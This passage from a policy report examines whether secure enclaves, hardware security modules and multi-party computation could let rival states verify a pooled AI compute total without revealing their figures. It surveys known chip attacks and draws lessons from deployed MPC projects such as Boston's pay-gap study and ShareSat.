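The trade makes little sense for a pooled total, because five figures take up a few dozen bytes. But the parties can't simply go back to the older chips, which are ageing. Intel no longer puts SGX in new desktop processors, and software attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt bypassed the protection on the old ones, though those flaws could be patched.

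### Flaws the makers do fix

The makers promise protection against a hostile hypervisor, and they fix software flaws when somebody reports them. ETH Zurich researchers disclosed the Fabricked attack in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that it gave a malicious host full access to protected memory with a 100 per cent success rate. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* dates the fixes for its server processors to November and December 2025, before the disclosure.

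The timing of Mior's fixes was worse. AMD lists firmware for it from August 2026, but planned to give server makers the remaining platform firmware only in December, a month after the attack became public. Skyfall, a flaw that lets a hypervisor read data from AMD's protected machines, was disclosed in the same week. It has had a microcode fix since August, with platform firmware due in November.

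Intel's chips have had flaws too. In August 2026, Intel released firmware updates for high-severity flaws in TDX (Intel, 2026) and, on the same day, microcode for another that affects its Xeon 6 processors (Intel, 2026). AMD has once gone beyond its promises by offering a fix for a flaw it considers out of scope. The flaw, described in AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, takes physical access to exploit.

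The five parties could use the attestation to check that many of these fixes are installed. For Fabricked, AMD lists the lowest safe version for each processor, and B's software could refuse to send the 240 to a machine running an older one. If a fix isn't ready, the parties can postpone an annual total by a month.

A fix for one attack often fails to stop the next. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists firmware that protects against BadRAM, an attack from 2024, but Battering RAM bypassed that fix within a year. Mior works on machines already patched against Fabricked. The parties to a ten-year agreement should expect several more such flaws. They can postpone a run only for flaws they know about, and an intelligence agency that finds a flaw has no reason to report it.

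### Why one stolen key endangers every chip

A chip maker's certificate shows that a genuine chip signed the attestation, but by itself it doesn't show which building the chip is in or whether somebody has opened the machine.

A could therefore buy a server with the same type of processor and spend a year extracting the signing key in its own laboratory, without touching the institute's machine. With that key, A could make any computer pass as a genuine chip running the agreed program. Chuang and colleagues did this with Intel's keys. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran jobs on a graphics processor with no protection. The chip maker can revoke a key once it knows about the theft, but a careful thief would give it no reason to suspect one.

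A would still have to make the other parties connect to the false machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research, led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, suggesting that an attacker can silently divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection that carries it, and none prevented the diversion. The flaw affects real systems, including WhatsApp's Private Processing.

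The run described earlier should be less exposed, because each party encrypts its figure with a key that the chip has signed. A machine without the matching private key can't read a diverted message. But if A's false machine has signed its own key with a stolen signing key, the parties will encrypt their figures for A.

The simplest defence is a list of approved chips. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, or checks that the hardware is in a known cloud data centre. A list is awkward for a company with thousands of servers, but the five parties need only one machine. They could record its chip's identity when they install it and reject all others. A key stolen from any other chip would be useless, and A would have to reach that one machine or get help from the chip's maker.

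### Guarding one machine together

The five could buy the machine together and keep it in a neutral country, in a room that opens only when all of them are present. They would also have to share control of its software, so that nobody can log in or change the BIOS alone. That would prevent both the kind of brief visit DDRop requires and a software attack like Mior.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that nobody has yet built a small cluster that rivals have secured jointly. A single server should be much easier to secure, and it has to be uncompromised only for the few minutes a year when it holds the figures.

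A tamper-evident case would help between runs. If opening the case leaves a mark that nobody can hide, the parties can check for one before they send anything and replace the machine if they find it. The same paper lists tamper-proof server enclosures as a problem for further research. Chip makers can build in physical protection when there is demand for it. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. Versal is a separate line from AMD's server processors, however.

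Guards and seals don't protect against a weakness the maker built in or against equipment that somebody tampered with before delivery. Buying the server from a randomly chosen shop makes such tampering less likely. A broken seal also doesn't show who broke it, so A could break one to delay an unwelcome total.

If the parties can reliably guard a room, they may not need an enclave. They could buy an ordinary laptop, remove its radio hardware and load a short program that they have all read. Each official would type in a figure without the others seeing it, everyone would read the answer, and then they would destroy the laptop. This might be the cheapest option for one total a year, but it would be impractical for monthly checks or for anomaly tests on data from 200 sites. For those, using an enclave in the guarded room adds protection in case a guard takes a bribe.

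### Chips that outsiders can inspect

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with enclaves is that hardware is hard to audit. OpenTitan and Caliptra partly address this. They are openly published designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that holds its keys and records which software it loads. Google started OpenTitan, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded Caliptra. Some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

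If the root of trust has an open design, experts from all five parties can check it for errors and hidden functions. But it is only a small part of a server processor. The cores and the memory encryption remain closed, and the physical attacks in the table exploit the memory encryption.

The parties also need to know that the factory built the chip as designed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists checking a scan of a chip's layout against the published design as an open problem.

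If somebody solves it, random selection would make the check very strong. Suppose the parties buy 100 chips, draw one at random for the enclave, and take the other 99 apart. If the maker altered two or more, at least one altered chip is among the 99 and the parties will find it. The maker can escape notice only if it alters exactly one chip and the draw happens to pick that one, a chance of 1 in 100. (This assumes that a scan finds every alteration.)

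The chip's key is a separate problem, because a maker that generates the key can copy it. Gloria Z mentions physically unclonable functions as a possible solution. These derive a key from tiny random manufacturing differences between chips, so nobody chooses it. The parties could then record the matching public key themselves at the guarded site, and would no longer need the maker's root key to identify the chip. They would still have to ensure that nobody read out the secret key at the factory.

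### Dedicated security modules

A hardware security module is a small, sealed computer that banks and certificate authorities use to protect their keys. Unlike a server processor, it is designed to resist physical attack. The stronger models erase their secrets if somebody opens the case or exposes them to unusual voltages or temperatures. Some can also run a customer's own program, including one that adds five numbers.

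For a pooled total, a security module would probably be a better choice than a cloud server. It has much less software to review, and its maker does promise some protection against the party that holds it. That protection is limited, and a state with a laboratory could buy a dozen modules to practise attacks on.

The module still requires trust in its maker. Most designs are closed, so buyers rely on government certificates. The United States and Canada run the best-known scheme, and China has its own. A Chinese official has no more reason to accept an American certificate for a module than Intel's certificate for a processor. Dedicated security equipment from a neutral country can also be compromised, as Crypto AG's was.

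### Splitting the figures between makers

If the parties cannot all accept one chip maker, they can use chips from two. Each party splits its figure into two secret shares and sends one to an enclave on an American chip and the other to an enclave on a Chinese chip. The enclaves add up their shares as MPC servers do. Somebody who breaks only one of the chips, or holds only one maker's root key, learns nothing about the figures.

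The messaging service Signal has built a similar system, which its developers described in 2024. It splits the secrets for recovering users' accounts between enclaves from Intel, AMD and Amazon, hosted by three different cloud companies. The design protects against one broken product, but not against the US government, because all of these companies are American.

Where the machines are located matters as much as who made them. Suppose the American chip maker answers to A's government and the Chinese maker to B's. Each government can then attack a chip either through the maker that answers to it or by holding the machine.

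| Arrangement | Shares A's government could read | Shares B's government could read |
|---|---|---|
| American chip at A's site, Chinese chip at B's | those on the American chip | those on the Chinese chip |
| American chip at B's site, Chinese chip at A's | both | both |
| Both chips at a jointly guarded site | those on the American chip | those on the Chinese chip |

It is safer for each side to host a chip from its own maker than to swap machines so that each holds the other's chip. Swapping sounds fair, but it is the worst choice because each government could then attack one chip through the chip's maker and the other physically.

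Between A and B, that arrangement is equivalent to ordinary MPC on two servers, because each government can open its own chip. The enclaves still keep out hackers and dishonest employees. They do less for C, D and E, who must trust A and B not to combine their shares. The jointly guarded site is better for those three, because A and B couldn't simply open the machines there and would need their chip makers' help to read anything.

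Using two makers also helps less if the same attack breaks both chips. If A had an independent one-in-five chance of breaking each chip, it would have a one-in-25 chance of breaking both. But TEE.fail and DDRop each affect both Intel and AMD, because the two companies made similar compromises in encrypting the same kind of memory. A Chinese chip that encrypts its memory similarly could have the same weakness.

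Splitting the figures also does not by itself keep the answer correct, so the enclaves need the same tags that protect MPC servers from each other. Either enclave could also stop the run. Most of the added work is in the review, because experts from every party would have to examine two kinds of chip, two sets of firmware and two versions of the program. American export controls could make it hard for those experts to work with Huawei or Hygon at all.

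## Where multi-party computation has been used, and at what cost

MPC needs no chip maker's root key, and organisations have used it on real confidential data for years. Varkel (2026), in *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat*, identifies a 2008 Danish sugar-beet auction as the first real use and says that Estonian government agencies have since used MPC to link education and tax records. Its applications to pay statistics in Massachusetts, a shared service for European statistical offices, and satellite collision analysis are closer to what a compute agreement would need.

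### Boston's pay gap

In 2013 the city of Boston wanted to measure how much less local employers paid women than men. Employers promised to supply payroll totals, but nobody would agree to hold the data. According to *PETs in Practice*, an Open Data Institute case study (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024), both the companies and the outside bodies that might have held the data feared lawsuits if the figures became public. Boston University, which was already working with the city, suggested multi-party computation.

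*Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, describes the protocol, which splits each figure into two additive shares. An employer fills in a spreadsheet on a web page with pay totals by sex, ethnicity and job level. The browser adds a large random number, called a mask, to each total. The university receives the masked totals, and the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which runs the study, receives the masks. Each body adds up what it has, and subtracting the sum of the masks from the sum of the masked totals gives the total for all employers.

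Accounts differ on who does the final subtraction. Lapets and colleagues write that the council receives the result, while according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*, the party holding the masks sends the sum of the masks to the university.

The protection depends on two organisations in the same city not combining their records, which would let them read every employer's totals. The encrypted masks also pass through the university's server, so an intruder who copied that server and stole the council's key could read the totals too. Lapets and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that both bodies are semi-honest, because both want the study to succeed. Himmelsbach and colleagues add that by colluding, both would risk their reputations and expose themselves to legal claims. This protection is probably good enough for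 payroll totals, but an intelligence agency would not find it difficult to break into both organisations.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Gender and Racial wage Gaps in Boston by the Numbers* lists the participants in the first four reports:

| Report | Employers | Employees covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | 112,600 |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,000 |
| 2019 | 123 | 140,000 |
| 2021 | 134 | 156,000 |

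A fifth report followed in 2023. The 2017 data covered about 16 per cent of the Greater Boston workforce and showed a wider pay gap than the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics had estimated. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar a white man earned, and black women earned 52.

Between 2017 and 2019, the number of employers in the voluntary pay study rose while the number of employees covered fell, so some large employers probably dropped out. A pay study can still be useful without them, but a compute total would be nearly worthless without A.

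The calculation is mostly addition and basic statistics, which take a computer almost no time, but a session lasts about two weeks because employers submit their figures when it suits them. Only the university's server has to stay online.

### Massachusetts makes reporting compulsory

A July 2024 Massachusetts law extended the idea to employers with 100 or more staff in the state. The state chose Boston University to build the system and has published two reports, in mid-2025 and in July 2026. Neither measures the private-sector pay gap, because employers submit a copy of a form they already send to the federal government, and that form does not currently include pay. According to the state's *Workforce Data Reporting FAQs*, the federal government collected pay data on it only for 2017 and 2018.

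Only the forms from state and local governments include pay, and they report it in salary bands. The top band starts at $70,000 and contains most of the employees, so it hides most of the pay differences between them. As a result, the state's wage reports so far are mainly about who holds which jobs.

The collection method also differs from Boston's. Employers upload readable copies of their forms to the secretary of state's website, and the secretary must by law pass them to the labour department by 1 April. According to the Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development's *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* (2026), the research team then kept the files in a locked room, on computers that had never been connected to the internet. Software read the numbers off the forms, and staff corrected the large errors by hand. The team used MPC only after this, for the analysis,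 and added random noise to the results. Each published count of private-sector employees has a 95 per cent chance of being within 45 of the true number.

MPC hides much less here than in Boston, because the state and the research team both hold the data in readable form. In Boston, each employer's browser splits its figures before anyone else sees them. A government that can compel employers to report has little need to hide their reports from itself. No one can compel rival states to report, so a compute agreement would have to work like the voluntary Boston system, with each party splitting its own figure.

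### A shared service for statistical offices

Eurostat's JOCONDE project set out to save statistical offices from building a new system for each study. *JOCONDE D1.1 Usage Scenarios and System Requirements* (Talviste, Tali and colleagues, 2025) reports that offices hesitate to adopt such systems partly because development is expensive and specialists are scarce. A single shared service would let offices split the development expense and draw on the same specialists.

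The design has three layers. One manages membership, another handles the agreement on each calculation, and the third does the calculation. A joint study would run like this:

1. Each participating office installs a program called a service node on its own computers.
2. One office drafts a specification that fixes the data, the algorithm, the servers and who receives the result. An authorised person at every office signs it.
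3. Each computing party starts a fresh confidential virtual machine, and the machines check each other's attestations.
4. Staff at each office split their data into secret shares on their own node and send the shares to those machines.
5. The machines run the MPC program and release the result to the people named in the specification. The input data is then erased.

JOCONDE's enclaves add a second barrier on top of MPC. Enclaves would do the same if the parties split their figures between American and Chinese chips, although JOCONDE's design does not require different chip makers.

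Tali and colleagues require that the system have no single point of trust and that the operator be unable to attack members' data through the parts it runs. However, Eurostat issues the certificates that identify members, and Talviste advises participants to confirm each other's keys through a separate channel. Each office also has to trust its own service node. For each study, the participants choose a protocol that protects against semi-honest or malicious servers, with or without assuming an honest majority. The design allows the strictest setting, which rival states would want.

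The JOCONDE project ended in March 2026, five years after Eurostat first proposed the concept. Cybernetica, the contractor, says it delivered a full specification and a small prototype that showed the idea was feasible. The prototype's planned test cases were matching countries' population registers and analysing data on roaming mobile phones. Cybernetica's announcement gives no running times and leaves the production system to future projects. JOCONDE therefore offers a design that others could copy, but no evidence yet of how such a service performs in daily use.

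### Satellites that might collide

Satellite operators have a stronger reason for secrecy. To predict a collision, they need precise orbits for both objects, but Suh, Hibbard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Encrypted Computation of Collision Probability for Secure Satellite Conjunction Analysis* that an enemy could use such data to attack a satellite. A competitor could also work out whether the satellite is still operating and how long it is likely to last. A bad prediction can lead to serious damage. In 2009 a working American commercial satellite hit a dead Russian one, leaving more than 1,800 pieces of debris over 10 centimetres across.

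With MPC, each operator enters its satellite's position, velocity and margin of error as secret shares. The servers calculate the probability that the two satellites will come closer than their combined radii. The standard method integrates a bell-shaped curve over a disc, which takes division, square roots and exponentials of hidden fractions. This calculation is far harder than any that a compute ceiling requires.

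In *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, Kamm and Willemson (2013) built the floating-point operations for Sharemind, Cybernetica's MPC system, and found the collision analysis feasible. In 2014 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed that satellite operators use MPC for this analysis. Suh and colleagues describe the early feasibility work, which assumed semi-honest operators and estimated running time from circuit size.

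In *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016) reported that a working version for two operators, with no outside server, took "only a few minutes" on an ordinary laptop. They proved it secure against semi-honest operators and showed how to add tags to protect against malicious ones. That time presumably applies to the semi-honest version.

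Cybernetica is developing the current project, ShareSat, with support from the European Space Agency. It uses three servers that are assumed to be semi-honest and not to collude. The operators learn which two objects are involved, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach. Varkel reports that the whole process takes about seven minutes for each close approach. At that rate, one set of servers could check about 200 a day, enough for a list of risky encounters that a less compute-intensive method has already picked out.

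Operators do not use ShareSat routinely. In October 2025 Cybernetica (2025) advertised for a collision-avoidance company to build it into an existing service. It said that the system had been validated only in a laboratory and that it did not plan to sell ShareSat separately. Cybernetica has worked on the problem since 2013, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

One reason may be that satellite operators already have an intermediary for sharing collision data. The Space Data Association's *10 Years of Change in SSA* (2020) describes a central data centre that has helped them do this since 2010. MPC offers little to operators that trust the centre, and those that don't may also distrust a new system from abroad. Cybernetica's chief scientist named building international trust as one of the project's challenges.

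### Easier arithmetic, harder participants

| System | Who supplies data | Data from each | Relations between them | Gain from a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston pay studies | 69 to 134 employers | a spreadsheet of pay totals | business competitors | small |
| Massachusetts reports | about 1,500 employers | one form | mostly strangers | small |
| JOCONDE | two or more organisations | up to a whole register | partners under EU law | small |
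| ShareSat | two operators | dozens to hundreds of positions and velocities | sometimes rival militaries | usually negative |
| Compute ceiling | five states or companies | one number a year, or a few hundred | rivals | large |

A compute total would involve fewer parties than the Boston studies and much less data than JOCONDE. Even with anomaly tests on 200 data centres, the calculation would be simpler than ShareSat's. Nothing in the table suggests that the computation for a compute agreement would be too large or too slow.

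The incentive to report honestly is much weaker for compute than it was in Boston. The average Boston employer accounted for less than 1 per cent of the total in 2021, so a lie would hardly have changed the published gap. But 44 per cent of the compute total comes from A, which can bring the group under the ceiling by understating its figure by a fifth.

Satellite operators may be as hostile to each other as the parties to a compute agreement, but an operator that enters a false orbit risks losing its own satellite. It could still fake a near miss to make a rival waste fuel on a manoeuvre, or enter a series of invented orbits to locate a secret satellite. The second attack resembles A's repeated threshold checks with false entries. Both attacks are specialised, whereas parties under a compute ceiling are ordinarily tempted to report too little.

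The Boston system and ShareSat both assume semi-honest servers. JOCONDE allows for malicious ones, but nobody has used it outside a prototype. These projects therefore provide good evidence that organisations with a shared goal can run MPC, but almost no evidence of what happens when a participant wants the result to be wrong. Protocols for that case exist and are fast enough, but a compute agreement would use them in a way that none of these projects has tried.

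### Persuading people to take part

Boston's project took two years from conception to first use. Himmelsbach and colleagues attribute this partly to the time the university spent persuading companies to trust an unfamiliar technique and partly to the work of making it usable without special equipment. The developers chose web browsers and Excel files because every employer already had them. They also ran training sessions, which continue today.

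They chose a semi-honest protocol partly because it was easy to explain. Business leaders could follow the idea of adding a random number and subtracting it later, which Himmelsbach and colleagues call a major reason for the project's success. A compute agreement would have to choose between a protocol that leaders can understand and one that withstands malicious servers. The second kind also needs tags, tested triples and commitments, which few ministers or chief executives will follow, so they would have to rely on their own cryptographers. States have many cryptographers, and persuading five parties should take fewer meetings than persuading 134, but each of the five would examine the system far more suspiciously.

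The legal work was also substantial. In Boston, MPC solved a legal problem as much as a technical one, because neither the university nor the council held readable payroll data that could expose them to a lawsuit. JOCONDE's lawyers compared its design with EU data-protection and cybersecurity law and concluded that it would help users comply. Only one of the project's seven deliverables was working software. The other six covered requirements, technology, law, governance, architecture and a plan for building trust.

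Stealth Software Technologies, the contractor for an American case study, similarly says in *Secure Multiparty Computation* (America's DataHub Consortium) that MPC makes it easier to win support for data sharing only when the administrative arrangements are also in place. The pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic is consistent with this, since people writing and approving code took up nearly all the time.

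### Mistakes in figures nobody can see

A large collection of forms can contain many errors. In Massachusetts, the team received 2,294 submissions from private and nonprofit employers, of which 1,526 were usable, covering about 760,000 employees. The team could not extract data from 332 submissions, some of which were illegible or in the wrong format, and another 436 did not cover organisations in Massachusetts.

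The team found many errors by reading the forms. It compared the numbers in each table with its row and column totals, and corrected any discrepancy of more than 20 people. It estimates that the remaining errors affect at most 15,823 people, about 2 per cent of those covered.

If each employer had submitted only secret shares, nobody could have looked at a suspicious form. Lapets and colleagues warn that a mistake then affects the result irreversibly and is often impossible to repair. The Boston system reduces this risk by letting employers correct and resubmit their figures until the session closes, but this helps only if the employer notices the mistake.

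The developers ran into another kind of error in 2018, when they adapted the system for nine companies that wanted to measure their spending with minority-owned businesses. The software accepted no number above 2³² − 1, about 4.3 billion, and at least one company's figure was too large. The team recovered from the error. The same problem could easily occur in a compute agreement, since 7 × 10²⁶ operations is far above that limit even when counted in billions.

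An error that produces a plausible figure is worse. If A means to enter 310 but types 31, the range proof accepts it, the tags are valid and the total comes to 421. Nobody has cheated, but all five parties believe they are well below the ceiling.

The servers can catch many such slips with the same check that the Massachusetts team used. If A enters four quarterly figures and a separate annual total, the servers can test whether they agree without revealing any of them. JOCONDE's design includes checks of this kind, which the participants agree on beforehand. A check against electricity use would also catch the missing zero. (Matching totals do nothing against a deliberate lie, because A can make its false figures add up.)

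The program can be wrong even when the data is right. ShareSat has to estimate where a satellite is between recorded positions, and its first version simply drew a straight line between two points. Varkel tested this on real trajectories from the European Space Agency by deleting a known position and asking the servers to reconstruct it. The straight line missed by 15 kilometres on average, while a curve through six points missed by 3 centimetres. The target was one metre. (Deleting the position doubled the gap between points from one minute to two, so the straight line would do better in normal use, though still far too badly.)

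Cybernetica had always meant the straight line as a placeholder. But with secret orbits, the error would have shown up only as a wrong probability, which is hard to tell from a correct one. Varkel could measure the error only because the test positions were known. The parties to a compute agreement should likewise run the whole system on invented figures first, so that everyone can check the total by hand.

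### Staff and upkeep

Once the Boston system was running, it needed little maintenance. Most of the work comes before each session, when the university has to write code for any new questions, because nobody can change the questions after the session starts. The university supplied the council with engineers at a reduced price, and a commercial contractor would have cost more.

The 2026 Massachusetts report names four team leaders, four project staff and three advisers. They processed the forms and produced the results between January and April, and much of the work was building software to read the forms. Five parties that typed in their own numbers would avoid that work.

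JOCONDE's design gives each organisation four roles: organising the study, supplying the data, collecting the result and holding the authority to sign. One person might fill several. If each party to a compute agreement also runs a server, it needs engineers to maintain the machine, cryptographers to review every version of the program, and officials who can investigate when a run fails. The team could probably be five to ten people per party, most of them part-time after the first year, but nobody has run such a system and the number is a guess.

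When a system runs only once a year, staff leave, certificates expire and software libraries change between runs, and the parties may not discover the resulting problems until the day the total is due. Monthly rehearsals with invented figures would keep the system working and the staff in practice. Rehearsals reveal nothing about anyone's compute, so no party would have a good reason to miss one.
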